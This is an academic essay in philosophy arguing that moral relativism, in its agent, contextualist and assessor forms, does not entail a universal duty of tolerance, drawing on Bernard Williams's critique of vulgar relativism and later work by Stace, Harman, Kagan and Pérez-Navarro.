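# Why moral relativism does not entail a universal duty of tolerance

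## What moral relativism and tolerance each claim

Moral relativism is the view that moral judgments are true or justified only relative to a moral standard, usually that of a society. If relativism is true, polygamy may be wrong by one society's standard and permissible by another's, and there is no further fact about which society is right. The view belongs to metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral judgments mean and what could make them true.

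Many people infer from moral relativism that, since morality varies from society to society, no society should condemn another or interfere with its way of life. Most philosophers reject this inference, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004). The British philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Interlude: Relativism* (1972), called relativism that draws this conclusion "vulgar" and judged it inconsistent. Whether the conclusion follows depends on what relativists assert and what tolerance asks of people, and everyday speech is loose about both.

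### Three claims that share a name

People use "relativism" for three different claims. An anthropologist may report that some societies accept polygamy and others condemn it, which is a claim about what people believe. A philosopher may add that "polygamy is wrong" is true relative to some of those societies and false relative to others, which is a claim about what makes moral beliefs true. Someone else may conclude that the societies that condemn polygamy ought to leave polygamists elsewhere alone, which is a claim about how to behave.

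Descriptive relativism is the empirical claim that societies disagree deeply about morality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* retells an ancient example from the Greek historian Herodotus. The Persian king Darius asked some Greeks what payment would persuade them to eat their dead fathers' bodies, as a people called the Callatiae did. They answered that nothing would. Darius then asked some Callatiae whether they would burn their fathers' bodies, as the Greeks did, and they were just as appalled.

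Stories like this show that customs differ, but descriptive relativists need to show that basic moral values differ too. Two societies can share a value and apply it in different conditions. Suppose both care above all about the welfare of women and children. One has lost many of its men in war and allows polygamy so that widows have a household to join. The other has suffered no such loss and forbids it. Their marriage laws conflict even though they share the same basic morality. Critics of descriptive relativism explain many apparent moral disagreements in this way, or trace them to differing factual and religious beliefs. They also note that very different societies prohibit lying, stealing and killing, and that versions of the Golden Rule appear in the *Analects* of Confucius and in Buddhist texts. How deep the remaining disagreement goes is still an open empirical question.

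Metaethical relativism is the claim that moral judgments are true or justified only relative to a moral standard. The word "relativism" on its own is best reserved for this claim. *What is Moral Relativism?* (Harman, 1978) illustrates one version of it with the word "tall". George may be tall for a man but short for a basketball player, and it makes no sense to ask whether he is tall, period. Likewise, on this version, "polygamy is wrong" is incomplete until one specifies the set of moral demands relative to which it is wrong.

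Moral relativists think that moral verdicts can differ even when the circumstances match, because basic values differ. This is easy to confuse with the truism that right conduct depends on circumstances. One ought to drive on the left in England and on the right in France, but, as Harman noted, a single principle covers both countries: drive on the side that law and custom prescribe. Likewise, someone who judges acts only by their consequences might think polygamy right where it does good and wrong where it does harm. That person is not a relativist, because both verdicts could be true for everybody. Relativists also think that the standards of justification themselves differ between societies and that there is no rational way to choose between them. This is stronger than the undisputed point that societies with different evidence may be justified in different beliefs.

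Descriptive relativism does not establish metaethical relativism. People have disagreed for centuries about the age of the Earth, but the Earth still has an age. To support metaethical relativism, relativists usually argue that many basic moral disagreements cannot be rationally resolved, even between people who know all the facts and make no mistakes in reasoning. Their main opponents are moral objectivists, who hold that some moral judgments are true for everyone, whatever their society accepts. An objectivist can be unsure whether polygamy is wrong and still think the answer is the same for everyone.

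Relativists also differ from moral skeptics, who think that no moral judgment is justified. Relativists think that many moral judgments are true or justified relative to some standard. They can therefore still praise, blame and hold views about tolerance. The dispute is over which of those views their theory supports.

The third claim, that people ought not to interfere with those whose morality differs from their own, is a moral claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry treats it as something people have often thought relativism implies, not as a kind of relativism. Some writers call it "normative relativism", but that label is ambiguous. Harman used nearly the same phrase for the view that two people can be subject to different moral demands with no deeper shared demand to explain the difference. The philosopher Richard Brandt used it for the view that an act is wrong if some person or group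 thinks it wrong. Neither view is a rule about leaving other people alone, so "duty of tolerance" is a clearer name for the third claim.

### Whose standard counts

The claim that moral judgments are relative to a society's standard does not specify which society. Agent relativists judge an act by the standard of the person or society that performs it. Appraiser relativists judge it by the standard of whoever makes or assesses the judgment.

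Suppose that society A permits polygamy and society B forbids it, and that someone says of a particular polygamous marriage, "That is wrong." The two views then give these results:

| Who marries | Who judges | Agent relativism | Appraiser relativism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of A | Member of A | False | False |
| Member of A | Member of B | False | True |
| Member of B | Member of A | True | False |
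| Member of B | Member of B | True | True |

The two views agree whenever judge and judged come from the same society and disagree whenever they come from different ones, which is where questions of tolerance between societies arise. In the second row, a critic from B condemns a marriage in A. An agent relativist thinks she is mistaken, because A's standard governs and permits the marriage. An appraiser relativist thinks she has made no mistake, because her judgment is true by her own standard, just as a defender of the marriage in A speaks truly by his. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry calls appraiser relativism the more common position, but people who appeal to relativism in defense of other cultures often seem to have agent relativism in mind.

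### What tolerance requires

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on toleration, a person tolerates something when they judge it negatively, have the power to negate it, and deliberately refrain from doing so. The entry starts from the ordinary remark that someone has a high tolerance for pain. Nobody would speak of a high tolerance for pleasure, because tolerance involves a negative judgment.

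Suppose a polygamous family who married lawfully in society A settles in society B, where officials think the marriage wrong. If the officials could prosecute but decide not to, they are tolerating the marriage. If they saw nothing wrong with polygamy, they would have nothing to tolerate. If B had no working courts, they would be putting up with the marriage because they had no choice. If they failed to prosecute only because they had lost the file, the family would be just as safe, but the officials would not have tolerated the marriage.

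Disapproval is the part of tolerance that people most often forget. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on toleration points out that without disapproval, there is only indifference or affirmation. The disapproval also continues after someone decides not to interfere. Andrew Jason Cohen's *Toleration* (2013) cites Augustine's argument that force cannot produce genuine faith, so people must be left free if they are to reach salvation. Someone who accepts this argument has a reason not to use force against his neighbor's religion, but he can still believe that the religion is false and even ruinous.

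Refraining from interference is different from refraining from judgment. The popular lesson drawn from relativism, in the form that Williams attacked, forbids people both to "condemn" and to "interfere with" the values of another society. Condemning a practice can mean thinking it wrong or saying so in public. A government may think polygamy wrong and keep quiet, denounce it and do nothing more, or denounce it and impose sanctions. A duty of tolerance rules out the sanctions. It also rules out public denunciation if that counts as interference, as it might when, for example, a powerful state lectures a dependent one. But it cannot rule out disapproval itself, because tolerating a practice requires disapproving of it.

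Sometimes people ought to change their minds. Williams described travelers who come to see that conduct abroad is very different from the conduct it resembles, which they would deplore at home. He found it hard to believe that any missionary saw the men of a polygamous society as "seedy bigamists". A missionary who gave up that view would be better informed. Whether he was also more tolerant would depend on how he then treated whatever he still thought wrong.

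### Entailment and a universal duty

Premises entail a conclusion when they cannot be true while the conclusion is false. "Joseph has two wives" entails "Joseph is married" but not "Joseph's neighbors disapprove", even where disapproval is likely. One clear case in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false is enough to refute a claim of entailment.

Entailment is a demanding standard, and two ideas can be related without meeting it. Accepting relativism might make people gentler, and there is some evidence of a correlation, but a link between attitudes does not show that one belief logically commits anyone to the other. Relativism might also support tolerance when combined with another moral premise, such as that nobody should interfere with other people without a justification those people could accept. An extra moral premise like this is called a bridge principle. If the argument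 needs one, relativism alone does not entail the duty, and the argument's success depends on where the bridge principle gets its authority.

A universal duty of tolerance would require, roughly, that every person and every society refrain from interfering with conduct that another society's morality permits, even conduct they think wrong. "Universal" can refer to the duty's scope or its validity. A norm has universal scope if it is addressed to everyone, and universal validity if it is true or justified from every standpoint. A norm can have either feature without the other. Suppose the moral code of society B forbids polygamy to all of humanity, including people in society A who have never heard of B. That prohibition has universal scope, but a relativist will say that it is true only relative to standards like B's. "Parents ought to care for their children" is addressed only to parents,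 but an objectivist may well think it valid from every standpoint.

People who derive tolerance from relativism usually want a duty that forbids every society to interfere with the others. They also want that duty to be valid even for a society whose own morality commands it to stamp out polygamy wherever it finds it. If the duty were not universally valid, it would apply most strongly to societies that already value tolerance, and the worst offenders could truthfully say that they had done nothing wrong by their own standards.

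### Westermarck's hope and Stace's objection

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relativism*, advocates of relativism, particularly outside philosophy, often give tolerance as a reason for accepting it, because ranking one's own way of life above all others looks like ethnocentrism. Anthropologists did much to spread this outlook in the first half of the twentieth century. In a passage reproduced on Lander University's philosophy site, Ruth Benedict described morality as "a convenient term for socially approved habits". Melville Herskovits argued that people interpret their experience, and so form their judgments, through the culture they grew up in.

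In *Ethical Relativity* (1932), the Finnish social scientist Edward Westermarck argued that moral judgments rest on emotions and have no objective validity, which makes them relative to the person who feels the emotions more than to a society. Critics had called such views dangerous. Westermarck doubted that moral theory has much influence on practice, but suggested that if it has any, people who learned that there is no absolute standard would "perhaps" become more tolerant and more critical in their moral judgments. Timothy Stroup, in *Westermarck's Ethical Relativism* (1980), reads this as an empirical prediction, and Westermarck's wording supports that reading. People are often intolerant because they believe their own morality is the only one, so losing that belief would remove one cause of intolerance but leave others. Westermarck did not claim that everyone has a duty to be tolerant.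 Stroup also quotes Westermarck's warning that morality would suffer "a serious loss" if people accepted as right everything that anybody holds to be right.

The philosopher W. T. Stace took up the same sentence five years later in *The Concept of Morals* (1937). Stace granted that people who think any moral standard is as good as any other will probably be more tolerant. But he added that they will tolerate widow-burning, human sacrifice, slavery and torture, because one moral code or another has approved of each, and "this is not the kind of toleration that we want." In *Relativism and Tolerance Revisited*, Mark Ressler (2008) treats this as an attempt to refute relativism on the grounds that it requires people to tolerate atrocities, which they should not do. Later writers nicknamed this kind of argument the *argumentum ad Nazium* because Nazism became its main example.

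Stace's argument partly fails as a reply to Westermarck. William Swabey answered in 1942 that Westermarck had in mind that people would examine their moral judgments critically and keep the sincere ones, and a person who is still horrified by slavery after doing so has no reason to tolerate it. Stace's sentence also predicts how relativists will behave, and such a prediction cannot refute a theory about moral truth. To refute relativism, the argument needs the stronger premise that relativism commits its adherents to tolerating whatever any society approves. Relativism's admirers rely on the same premise when they recommend it as the foundation of tolerance. If that premise is false, both arguments fail. Stace also argued that relativism abolishes the difference between good and evil, and that argument does not depend on tolerance.

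## Williams's argument against vulgar relativism

*Interlude* is a six-page chapter of Williams's introductory book *Morality*. It interrupts a longer discussion of subjectivism, roughly the view that moral judgments depend on the attitudes of the people who make them. Williams called relativism "the anthropologist's heresy". Philosophers have since worked out more careful versions, but he chose a crude one because he thought it the most distinctive and the most influential. It consists of three propositions:

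1. "Right" means "right for a given society", and nobody can coherently use the word in any other way.
2. A practice is right for a society if it has a useful function there, such as helping the society to survive.
3. Therefore, it is wrong to condemn or interfere with the values of another society.

The second proposition borrows from functionalism, an approach in social science that explains customs by what they contribute to a society. A functionalist might explain a funeral feast by pointing out that it brings quarreling relatives together. Vulgar relativists, as Williams described them, go further and say that calling the feast right means that it makes this contribution.

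Williams thought the view had been popular with liberal colonialists, especially British administrators in parts of West Africa where white people held no land. He conceded that it may have done some good there, though he expected modern African nationalists to dislike its "tribalist and conservative implications". His main complaint was that the view is inconsistent, but an inconsistent doctrine can still restrain people who would otherwise have behaved worse.

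Williams did not name anyone who held all three propositions, and Fricker, in *Styles of Moral Relativism*, describes vulgar relativism as a view "he invents for the purpose" of refuting it. But at least one well-known document comes close, the *Statement on Human Rights* (1947) that Melville Herskovits wrote for the American Anthropological Association. According to the association's *2020 Statement on Anthropology and Human Rights* (2020), he was responding to a UNESCO survey made for the United Nations commission on human rights. Pomona College's lecture notes on ethical theory (2022) match passages of the 1947 statement to Williams's three propositions. Herskovits wrote that values are relative to the culture they come from, and that existing ways of life "meet the test of survival". He concluded that any worldwide standards must start from the idea that people are free only if they live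 by their own society's conception of freedom.

The Pomona notes also find two arguments in the statement that do not depend on relativism. One is that some values are universal and that leaving other societies alone is the best way to realize them. The other is that Europeans had behaved so badly abroad that the rest of the world needed every available barrier against them. Williams's objection does not apply to either argument.

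### The inconsistency

Vulgar relativists conclude that interfering with another society is wrong. But if "right" and "wrong" always mean right or wrong for some society, this conclusion is incomplete unless we specify which society. In *Wrestling with relativism*, Callcut asks "right for whom?" and imagines an aggressive warrior society debating whether to interfere with its neighbors. By that society's own values, interfering may well be right. Vulgar relativists want to tell the warriors that invading would be wrong, whatever their values are. They cannot say this consistently, because they also hold that nothing is right or wrong except for some society.

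Vulgar relativists could avoid the contradiction by reading "wrong" in the conclusion as "wrong for a given society". The conclusion would then be coherent, but it would no longer follow, because a practice can be right for the society that has it even if stopping it is not wrong for another society. A relativist might instead say that interference is wrong for *every* society. That claim is universal but still relative, so it does not contradict the first proposition. On the functionalist reading, however, it is an empirical generalization that interfering with other societies never serves a useful function for the society that does it. A single society that grew strong by conquest would refute it.

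Vulgar relativism therefore rules out the nonrelative conclusion and does not support the relative one. Williams had the nonrelative conclusion in mind when he called the view "clearly inconsistent", since people who appeal to relativism to defend tolerance usually want that conclusion. In *The Truth in Vulgar Relativism*, Bennigson (1999) replies that vulgar relativists can derive a duty of tolerance without it.

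### The Ashanti example

If the inconsistency is so plain, it is puzzling that intelligent people have missed it. Williams's explanation was that they slide from one sentence to another that sounds almost the same. His example was human sacrifice among the Ashanti, a West African people whose kingdom lay in what is now Ghana. The slide goes as follows:

1. Human sacrifice was right for the Ashanti.
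2. Human sacrifice was right among the Ashanti.
3. Human sacrifice among the Ashanti was right.
4. We had no business to interfere with it.

A vulgar relativist can consistently assert the first sentence, provided that sacrifice did have a useful function in Ashanti society. The second sentence can be a loose way of repeating the first. In the third, the words "among the Ashanti" have moved, so they now identify which sacrifices the speaker means and no longer limit the sense in which those sacrifices were right. The word "right" is then not relative to any society, which the first proposition does not allow.

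The same confusion can arise with the word "tall". Tom may be tall among jockeys, meaning tall for a jockey. But if someone reports that there is a tall man among the jockeys, a listener may think Tom is tall by ordinary standards. Nobody makes this mistake about height, because everyone can see how tall Tom is, but it is easier to make about sacrifice, where the first sentence already sounds like a defense of the practice.

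The fourth sentence seems to follow from the third because, if the Ashanti were simply right to sacrifice people, outsiders who stopped them would be preventing people from acting rightly. The argument has already failed by this point, but this step is not conclusive either. When a soccer player shoots at the goal, neither the player nor the goalkeeper who stops the shot does anything wrong.

Williams then argued that a consistent vulgar relativist could say, at most, that it was right for *British* society not to interfere with the Ashanti, meaning that leaving them alone was functionally valuable for Britain. He made two objections to using this claim as a substitute for "we had no business to interfere".

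Williams's first objection was that the substitute claim is "certainly not all that was meant". People who say that the British had no business interfering usually mean that the Ashanti were entitled to be left alone, or that the British would have wronged them. The substitute claim is about what was good for Britain. If suppressing Ashanti customs had made British society function better, the same reasoning would have made suppression right for the British, and the Ashanti would have had no complaint that a vulgar relativist could recognize.

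The second objection was that the substitute is "very dubiously true". Williams did not argue for this, but it is hard to see how the survival of British society could have depended on leaving Ashanti rituals alone. A colonial government with few soldiers might well have found it cheaper to leave local customs in place, but that reason for restraint concerns the cost of running a colony and would disappear as soon as more soldiers arrived.

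Suppose that Ashanti society would have fallen apart without sacrifice. Then sacrifice was right for the Ashanti, in the functionalist sense, but whether stopping it was right for the British still depends on what stopping it would have done for Britain. A British duty to tolerate sacrifice follows only if we add the premise that the British ought to care whether Ashanti society falls apart. Many people would accept that premise, but it is a moral premise that the theory does not supply.

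### Disagreement about tolerance itself

The Ashanti example relies on the functionalist reading of "right for", which a relativist could give up. Williams had another objection in *Interlude* that doesn't depend on that reading. He thought the "central confusion" of relativism was to start from the fact that societies have different values and try to derive a principle, binding on all of them, about how they should treat one another. If societies have ultimate moral disagreements, they can also disagree about how to regard other moralities. If one society believes that it has a duty to convert its neighbors and another believes that foreigners' customs are none of its concern, the fact that they differ is no reason to side with the second.

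Williams added that morality tends to reach beyond the group that practices it. A moral rule applies to everyone of a certain kind. In a tribal morality that may mean only members of the tribe, but he thought that moralities progressively come to cover "persons as such". People also internalize their moral reactions. Someone who grew up horrified by cruelty will not stop being horrified when she crosses a border, and if she did, we might doubt that she had minded it much at home. This is why Williams said that "when in Rome do as the Romans do" is at best a principle of etiquette. A visitor can easily learn a new greeting, but it is much harder for her to watch calmly while her hosts do something she has always thought monstrous, even if nobody asks her to join in.

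Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), went further and attacked the idea that "right" means "right for a given society". He imagined a very traditional society whose members had never reflected on their way of life. Before they met outsiders, they would have had no reason to mean "right for us" by "right", because they had never thought of an alternative to "us". Once they met outsiders, they would have to decide what to make of them, and it would be too late to discover that their moral words had always applied only to their own society. Williams concluded that an outlook can include claims about the whole world even if its disagreements with other outlooks cannot be settled objectively.

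Williams stated vulgar relativism as a theory about what people mean, and his argument against that theory is good. It is less effective against a theory about what makes moral judgments true. Fricker reports that Harman later compared moral judgments to judgments about motion, which are true only relative to a frame of reference. For most of history, people who said that something was moving did not mean "relative to a frame of reference", but motion was relative anyway. A relativist of Harman's kind can therefore accept everything Williams says about the traditional society. But this kind of relativism still does not support a universal duty of tolerance, because that duty would itself be true relative to only some moral frameworks.

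### Functionalism and the boundaries of a society

Williams also thought that the functionalist part of vulgar relativism, the claim that a society needs certain values to survive, was weak in its own right. To test this claim, we have to know what counts as the same society surviving, and Williams considered two extreme answers.

Suppose first that a society is a cultural unit defined partly by its values. Then it cannot survive losing them, but only because whatever came afterward would count as a different society. Williams called this kind of necessity tedious. A chess club likewise needs chess to survive as a chess club, but it doesn't follow that its members would be worse off playing bridge.

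If instead a society survives as long as its members live and have descendants, the functionalist's claim has substance but is often false, because people can lose much of their culture and still have children. Williams's example was Welsh nationalists who described the survival of the Welsh language as a condition of the survival of Welsh society. He thought they sometimes gave the impression that Welsh *people* would not survive either, "as though the forgetting of Welsh were literally lethal". The nationalists' claim is obviously true if speaking Welsh is part of what makes a society Welsh, but obviously false if it is about whether people in Wales will stay alive. It seems both true and alarming only to someone who switches between these two meanings. Similarly, there are still Ashanti people in Ghana, although human sacrifice ended. Whether "Ashanti society" survived that change depends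 largely on how one uses the phrase.

Between these extremes, Williams saw room for "informative social science". A custom that looks marginal may be connected to so much else in a society that discouraging it causes far more upheaval than anyone expected. Or people who lose their institutions may live on in a "deracinated and hopeless condition". Williams thought that such claims can be true and would be extremely important to anyone deciding whether to interfere, but that they "cannot take over the work of deciding what to do". An official who learns that banning a ritual will demoralize a whole region has a reason not to ban it, but she still has to weigh that against what happens to the victims if the ritual continues.

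Williams complained that discussions of conflicts between societies rarely give a realistic picture of who is deciding what. He considered two kinds of case, open conflict and control. An example of open conflict was other countries' confrontation with Nazi Germany. Those countries could not have worked out how to respond from knowing what Nazi values did for German society. For control, he used the central government of Ghana and what remained of traditional Ashanti society within it, rather than colonial rule, which has additional complications.

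If the Ghanaian government wants to end a traditional Ashanti practice, a rule against interfering with other societies applies if the Ashanti are a separate society, but not if they and the government belong to one Ghanaian society. According to the Pomona notes, the government and the traditional Ashanti authorities may disagree about this. Functionalism does not help, because the practice might be useful to the Ashanti but harmful to Ghana as a whole, and one would have to know which society counts before drawing any conclusion. Williams thought the difficulty was even greater where the main issue is whether a group should be regarded as a society at all, and he gave the example of Black people in the United States.

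In his 1985 book, Williams argued that fully separate cultures are rare. Cultures and fragments of cultures constantly meet and change one another, so no practice is guaranteed to belong to a different culture and therefore to be immune to outsiders' judgment.

It is also unclear who speaks for a society. Fricker discusses a story, often told to suggest that moral standards vary with time and place, about medieval samurai who are said to have tested new swords by cutting down a random passerby. The story is meant to show that such killing was morally appropriate for a samurai in his own time. Following the philosophers Mary Midgley and Michele Moody-Adams, Fricker doubts that the passersby, their families, or anyone else who might have been killed next would have agreed. Calling the killings "right for medieval Japan" treats the samurai's view as everyone's. A functionalist can reply that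 a practice may help to keep a society going whether or not its victims approve. That is true, but it makes the step to tolerance look worse, because tolerance would then protect a practice that many people inside the society might want outsiders to stop.

### The Aztec temple and the burglar

Toward the end of *Interlude*, Williams tested the ban on condemning and interfering by considering the Spanish soldiers who went to Mexico with Hernán Cortés and saw the temples where the Aztecs sacrificed human beings. He used the soldiers' horror to show that condemnation can be reasonable, and the example of a burglar to answer people who say the Spaniards should not have interfered.

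Williams relied on the memoir of Bernal Díaz del Castillo, one of Cortés's soldiers. Fitch (2004), in *Spaniards Want to Visit a Temple*, reproduces a passage in which the Aztec ruler Moctezuma receives Cortés and his men politely at the Great Temple. An extract in PBS's *The Fall of the Aztecs* describes a temple where Díaz saw knives, trumpets and burned human hearts. Everything was "so clotted with blood" that he cursed the place, and the men hurried out because of the stench.

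Williams thought it would be absurd to call the soldiers' horror merely parochial or self-righteous. They were not refined moralists, and they were not applying a theory. Their horror showed that they saw the Indians as men and not as wild animals, which, as Williams remarked, their conduct did not always show. A soldier who felt nothing on learning that the hearts were human would have been treating the victims as if they did not matter. Condemning a foreign custom can therefore be a way of respecting foreigners, though relativists often call it a failure to respect them.

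The memoir is not ideal evidence of what the soldiers felt. Díaz wrote it much later in life, and the Spaniards cited human sacrifice to justify their conquest. In the PBS extract, he seems disgusted by the smell and by what he took to be devil worship, as well as by the killing. But Williams's argument requires only that someone could be horrified by the sacrifices because the victims were human beings, and that this reaction would be reasonable.

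Williams argued in 1985 that outsiders can be hostile to a ritual killing without making any anthropological mistake. They may understand the ritual quite differently from the people who perform it, but they can still see that it is the deliberate killing of a captive, and that is enough to make their hostility appropriate. This answers a version of the objection, which a relativist might raise, that the Spaniards misunderstood what they saw because the Aztecs did not think of the ritual as murder. Williams added that the outsiders need not blame anyone, since one can think a practice is terrible without deciding how far the people who grew up with it are at fault.

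Williams accepted that some reactions to foreign customs are parochial, like that of a missionary who sees polygamists as bigamists. But he rejected the demand that people must always give up their hostile reactions, even to practices they find inhuman. He said that such a demand would itself be "a particular moral view", and an implausible one.

He also complained that "every society has its own standards" is a painless maxim for someone studying a society from a distance, but less useful to someone who is faced with a human sacrifice and has to decide what to do. One familiar reply is that the Spaniards had no right to be in Mexico, so the sacrifices were none of their business. Williams said that "perhaps" this was so. But "they had no right to be there" is a nonrelative moral judgment, so a vulgar relativist cannot make it. Even if it is true, it does not settle what the Spaniards should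 have done once they were there. Williams asked what a burglar ought to do if he finds the owner of the house trying to murder somebody. The burglar should not be in the house, but it would be strange to conclude that he must let the murder go ahead.

The burglar example shows only that having no right to be somewhere does not entail a duty not to interfere with what happens there. It does not show that the Aztec sacrifices were wrong. The burglar and the owner presumably live under the same law and both believe that murder is wrong, whereas the Spaniards and the Aztecs disagreed about sacrifice, so the example leaves out the disagreement that interests relativists. It also does not justify the conquest, since stopping a murder would not entitle the burglar to keep the house.

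### How much Williams denied

Williams said that none of this excuses what people have done to other societies. Many have interfered when they should not have, or without understanding what they were interfering with, and their methods have often been more brutal than the practices they were trying to stop. These are good reasons against many interventions, including some that well-meaning people might propose now. But they are moral reasons and facts about particular cases, so an objectivist can accept them as readily as a relativist can.

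Williams denied that the nature of morality itself implies either that no society should ever interfere with another or that a person who meets a foreign practice must, if rational, accept it. Both claims could be false even if nearly every intervention in history had been a mistake. Someone can therefore agree with everything in the chapter and still oppose a particular intervention, or even support a strong general presumption against intervening, provided that they argue for the presumption on moral grounds.

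As Callcut points out, Williams agreed with relativists that ethical life is a human construction and called his own position "nonobjectivist"; he did not think he had shown morality to be objective. In 1985 he still called it "seriously confused" to derive a nonrelative duty of universal toleration from relativism, but he thought the people who do so are reacting to something real. Someone who learns how much moralities vary, and why, can go on saying "we are right and everyone else is wrong", but Williams found that a "remarkably inadequate response". His own response, which he called the relativism of distance, was to withhold moral judgment from some ways of life that nobody could now adopt.

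## What each form of relativism says about a duty of tolerance

Williams attacked a crude relativism on which "right" means, roughly, "useful to a given society". A relativist who drops this functionalist definition avoids much of the criticism in *Interlude*. We can examine whether better versions of relativism do more to support tolerance by applying each to the same norm and the same two societies.

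Let T be the norm that every society ought to refrain from interfering with others. Suppose society A permits polygamy and its moral code contains T, while society B forbids polygamy and its code commands B to suppress it everywhere, including in A. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, relativism allows a norm like T to be true in some societies and false in others, and does not guarantee that it is true in any. This is correct in general, but the details depend on whose standard counts.

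### T in two societies

Agent relativists judge what a society does by that society's own code. A ought to refrain from interfering because its code requires that, but B ought to interfere because its code requires interference. T is the claim that *every* society ought to refrain, so it is false, whether people in A or people in B assert it.

Appraiser relativism includes two theories, which differ over whose standard determines whether a moral claim is true. Contextualists hold that the claim's truth depends on the context in which someone makes it, which normally means the speaker's standard. Assessor relativists hold that it depends on the context from which someone evaluates the claim, which normally means the evaluator's standard. The two theories can disagree only when someone evaluates another person's claim.

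| Who asserts T | Who assesses it | Agent relativism | Contextualism | Assessor relativism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member of A | Member of A | False | True | True |
| Member of A | Member of B | False | True | False |
| Member of B | Member of A | False | False | True |
| Member of B | Member of B | False | False | False |

In the third row, suppose a dissident in B tells her government that it ought to leave A alone. If B's code sets the standard for what she says, contextualists have to call her claim false, even contextualists in A, whose own code contains the norm she is appealing to. Assessor relativists in A can say she is right.

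The table assumes that each person's own society supplies the standard, but Pérez-Navarro (2021) points out in *No Matter Who* that it need not. He imagines a diner who has no preferences about food and so judges the claim "black pudding is tasty" by her friend's taste. Similarly, someone in B might sometimes speak or judge by A's code. Such cases would change individual entries in the table, but relativism does not require everyone to always use A's code.

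In the agent relativist's column, T is false even in the society that accepts it, which may seem harsh. Shelly Kagan explains why in *Answering Moral Skepticism*. Moral codes usually contain principles such as "lying is forbidden", not "lying is forbidden to members of this society". If one society's code forbids everybody to lie and another's permits everybody to tell white lies, agent relativism implies that each code is mistaken about the other society's members. T is mistaken about B in the same way, and a norm in B's code requiring every society to suppress polygamy would be mistaken about A.

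Kagan expects most relativists to avoid this result by reading each code as implicitly restricted to members of the society that has it. The norm in A's code is then true, but it requires only *A* to refrain from interfering. Agent relativists therefore cannot have a norm of tolerance that is both true and applies to every society. This makes T hardest to defend under agent relativism, the version that defenders of other cultures often seem to have in mind.

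### Universal scope without universal validity

T has universal scope because it applies to B as well as A. It would also have universal validity only if every entry in one of the table's columns were "True", and no column meets that condition. Every entry would become "True" if B adopted T, and "False" if A dropped T and adopted a code like B's. Relativism provides a way to work out whether T is true once we know what the codes contain, but it places no limit on what they contain.

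A member of A can consistently say that everyone, in B as well as in A, ought to be tolerant. If contextualism or assessor relativism is true, her statement is true by her own standard, and she does not have to add "but only for us". Her reason for making it comes from A's code. She would still have that reason if she gave up relativism but kept the code, and she would lose it if she remained a relativist but came to share B's morality. A general in B can just as consistently say that everyone ought to help suppress polygamy.

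Building the relativity into the norm itself does not establish a universal duty of tolerance either. The norm becomes "According to A's code, every society ought to refrain from interfering with others." This sentence is true no matter who says it or assesses it, but the general can agree that A's code includes this norm and still invade. Boghossian, in *Relativism about Morality*, makes the same point about the sentence "It's right to educate girls according to my moral code". He argues that people of any moral outlook can agree with it because it only describes what a code says, and he concludes that this kind of relativism gets rid of moral judgment. That conclusion may go too far, since someone who accepts a code does more than describe it. But his point is enough to defeat this proposal, because the version of T that everybody must accept does not require B to do anything.

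Relativists sometimes state their theory as a universal norm. Kagan takes relativism to include the claim that each person ought to obey the moral code of their own society, and he points out that this is itself a claim about what people ought to do. People who recommend relativism as a tolerant view may have this norm in mind. But under this norm, the citizens of B ought to obey B's code, and so ought to interfere with A. As Kagan notes, nothing in relativism requires a society's code to be tolerant, and a code might even require killing other people.

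### Alice, Beth and suspended judgment

Stace predicted that relativists would end up tolerating slavery and torture. In *The Way Things Go*, Pérez-Navarro (2022) replies that this objection works against contextualism but not against assessor relativism. He thinks contextualism requires people to suspend judgment about terrible practices, whereas assessor relativism forbids them to suspend judgment.

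Pérez-Navarro begins with two friends, Alice and Beth, choosing a starter in a restaurant. If Alice says that black pudding contains blood and Beth denies it, one of them is mistaken, and they can find out who by checking how it is made. If Alice says instead that eating black pudding is morally wrong and Beth denies that, it is harder to think of a fact that would settle the matter. Perhaps neither is mistaken, in which case philosophers call the disagreement faultless. Contextualists can explain this by saying that each woman speaks truly by her own moral standard, and Pérez-Navarro thinks Alice is likely to become more tolerant of Beth once she realizes this.

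He then changes the subject from black pudding to female genital mutilation. Alice says that it is morally wrong. Beth, whose standard permits it, says that it isn't. His argument against contextualism goes roughly as follows:

1. If contextualism is true, Alice's claim is true because it fits Alice's standard, and Beth's claim is true because it fits Beth's.
2. Alice wants to know whether the practice is wrong, period, and not whether it is wrong according to someone or other.
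3. Since both claims are simply true, Alice has to regard the two standards as equally good.
4. Alice can therefore only suspend judgment.

Assessor relativism, he argues, does not have this result. Alice evaluates the two claims by her own standard, which makes hers true and Beth's false. She can recognize that Beth's claim is true by Beth's standard, imagine herself in Beth's position, and may revise her own standard after comparing the two. But she cannot "jump over" her standard and view both from a neutral position. In *Equal Validity or Nonneutrality* (2022), Pérez-Navarro adds that anyone who declares both speakers right is relying on a neutral rule that a moral claim is true whenever it fits the speaker's standard. He thinks relativists should reject any such rule. Once we ask which speaker is right, he says, "we become participants in the discussion".

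The argument against contextualism fails at the last step. If two claims are both true, the natural response is to accept both, not to suspend judgment. Alice can do that because, on the simplest contextualist view, the claims don't contradict each other. MacFarlane (2021), in *Baghramian and Coliva, Relativism*, compares such claims to "I am cold" and "I am not cold", said by two people. The person who is cold has no reason to doubt it when she learns that someone else is warm. Likewise, if contextualism is right, Alice's own claim is true, so she can go on making it and acting on it. Other contextualists think the two claims do contradict each other, although each is correct in the context where it is made. But if Beth's claim is correct only in Beth's context, that gives Alice no reason to give up a claim that is correct in hers.

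Under assessor relativism, Alice gets a verdict by her own standard, as she does under contextualism when she is the one speaking. Pérez-Navarro could reply that she was asking whether the practice is wrong, *period*. But if "period" means apart from any standard, she can't learn that from assessor relativism either.

Contextualists cannot say that people with other standards are mistaken. A contextualist in A who is arguing with the general from B can truly say that B ought to stay out. But when he says that B ought to invade, she has to admit that this is true too. *The Problem for Normative Cultural Relativism* (Tilley, 1998) illustrates how strange this is with a man called Juan, who tells Yoko that her claim that abortion is morally right is perfectly true, and then adds that abortion is not morally right. An assessor relativist who disagreed with Yoko or the general would not say this,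 because she would judge their claims false by her own standard.

MacFarlane describes another difference, using the example of someone who says that licorice is tasty and later stops liking it. A contextualist will think that her earlier statement was accurate and that she need not retract it, while an assessor relativist will think that she should, because it is inaccurate by her current taste. If the general moved to A and came to accept its code, assessor relativism would require him to retract his call for an invasion, whereas contextualism would let him say that it had been true at the time.

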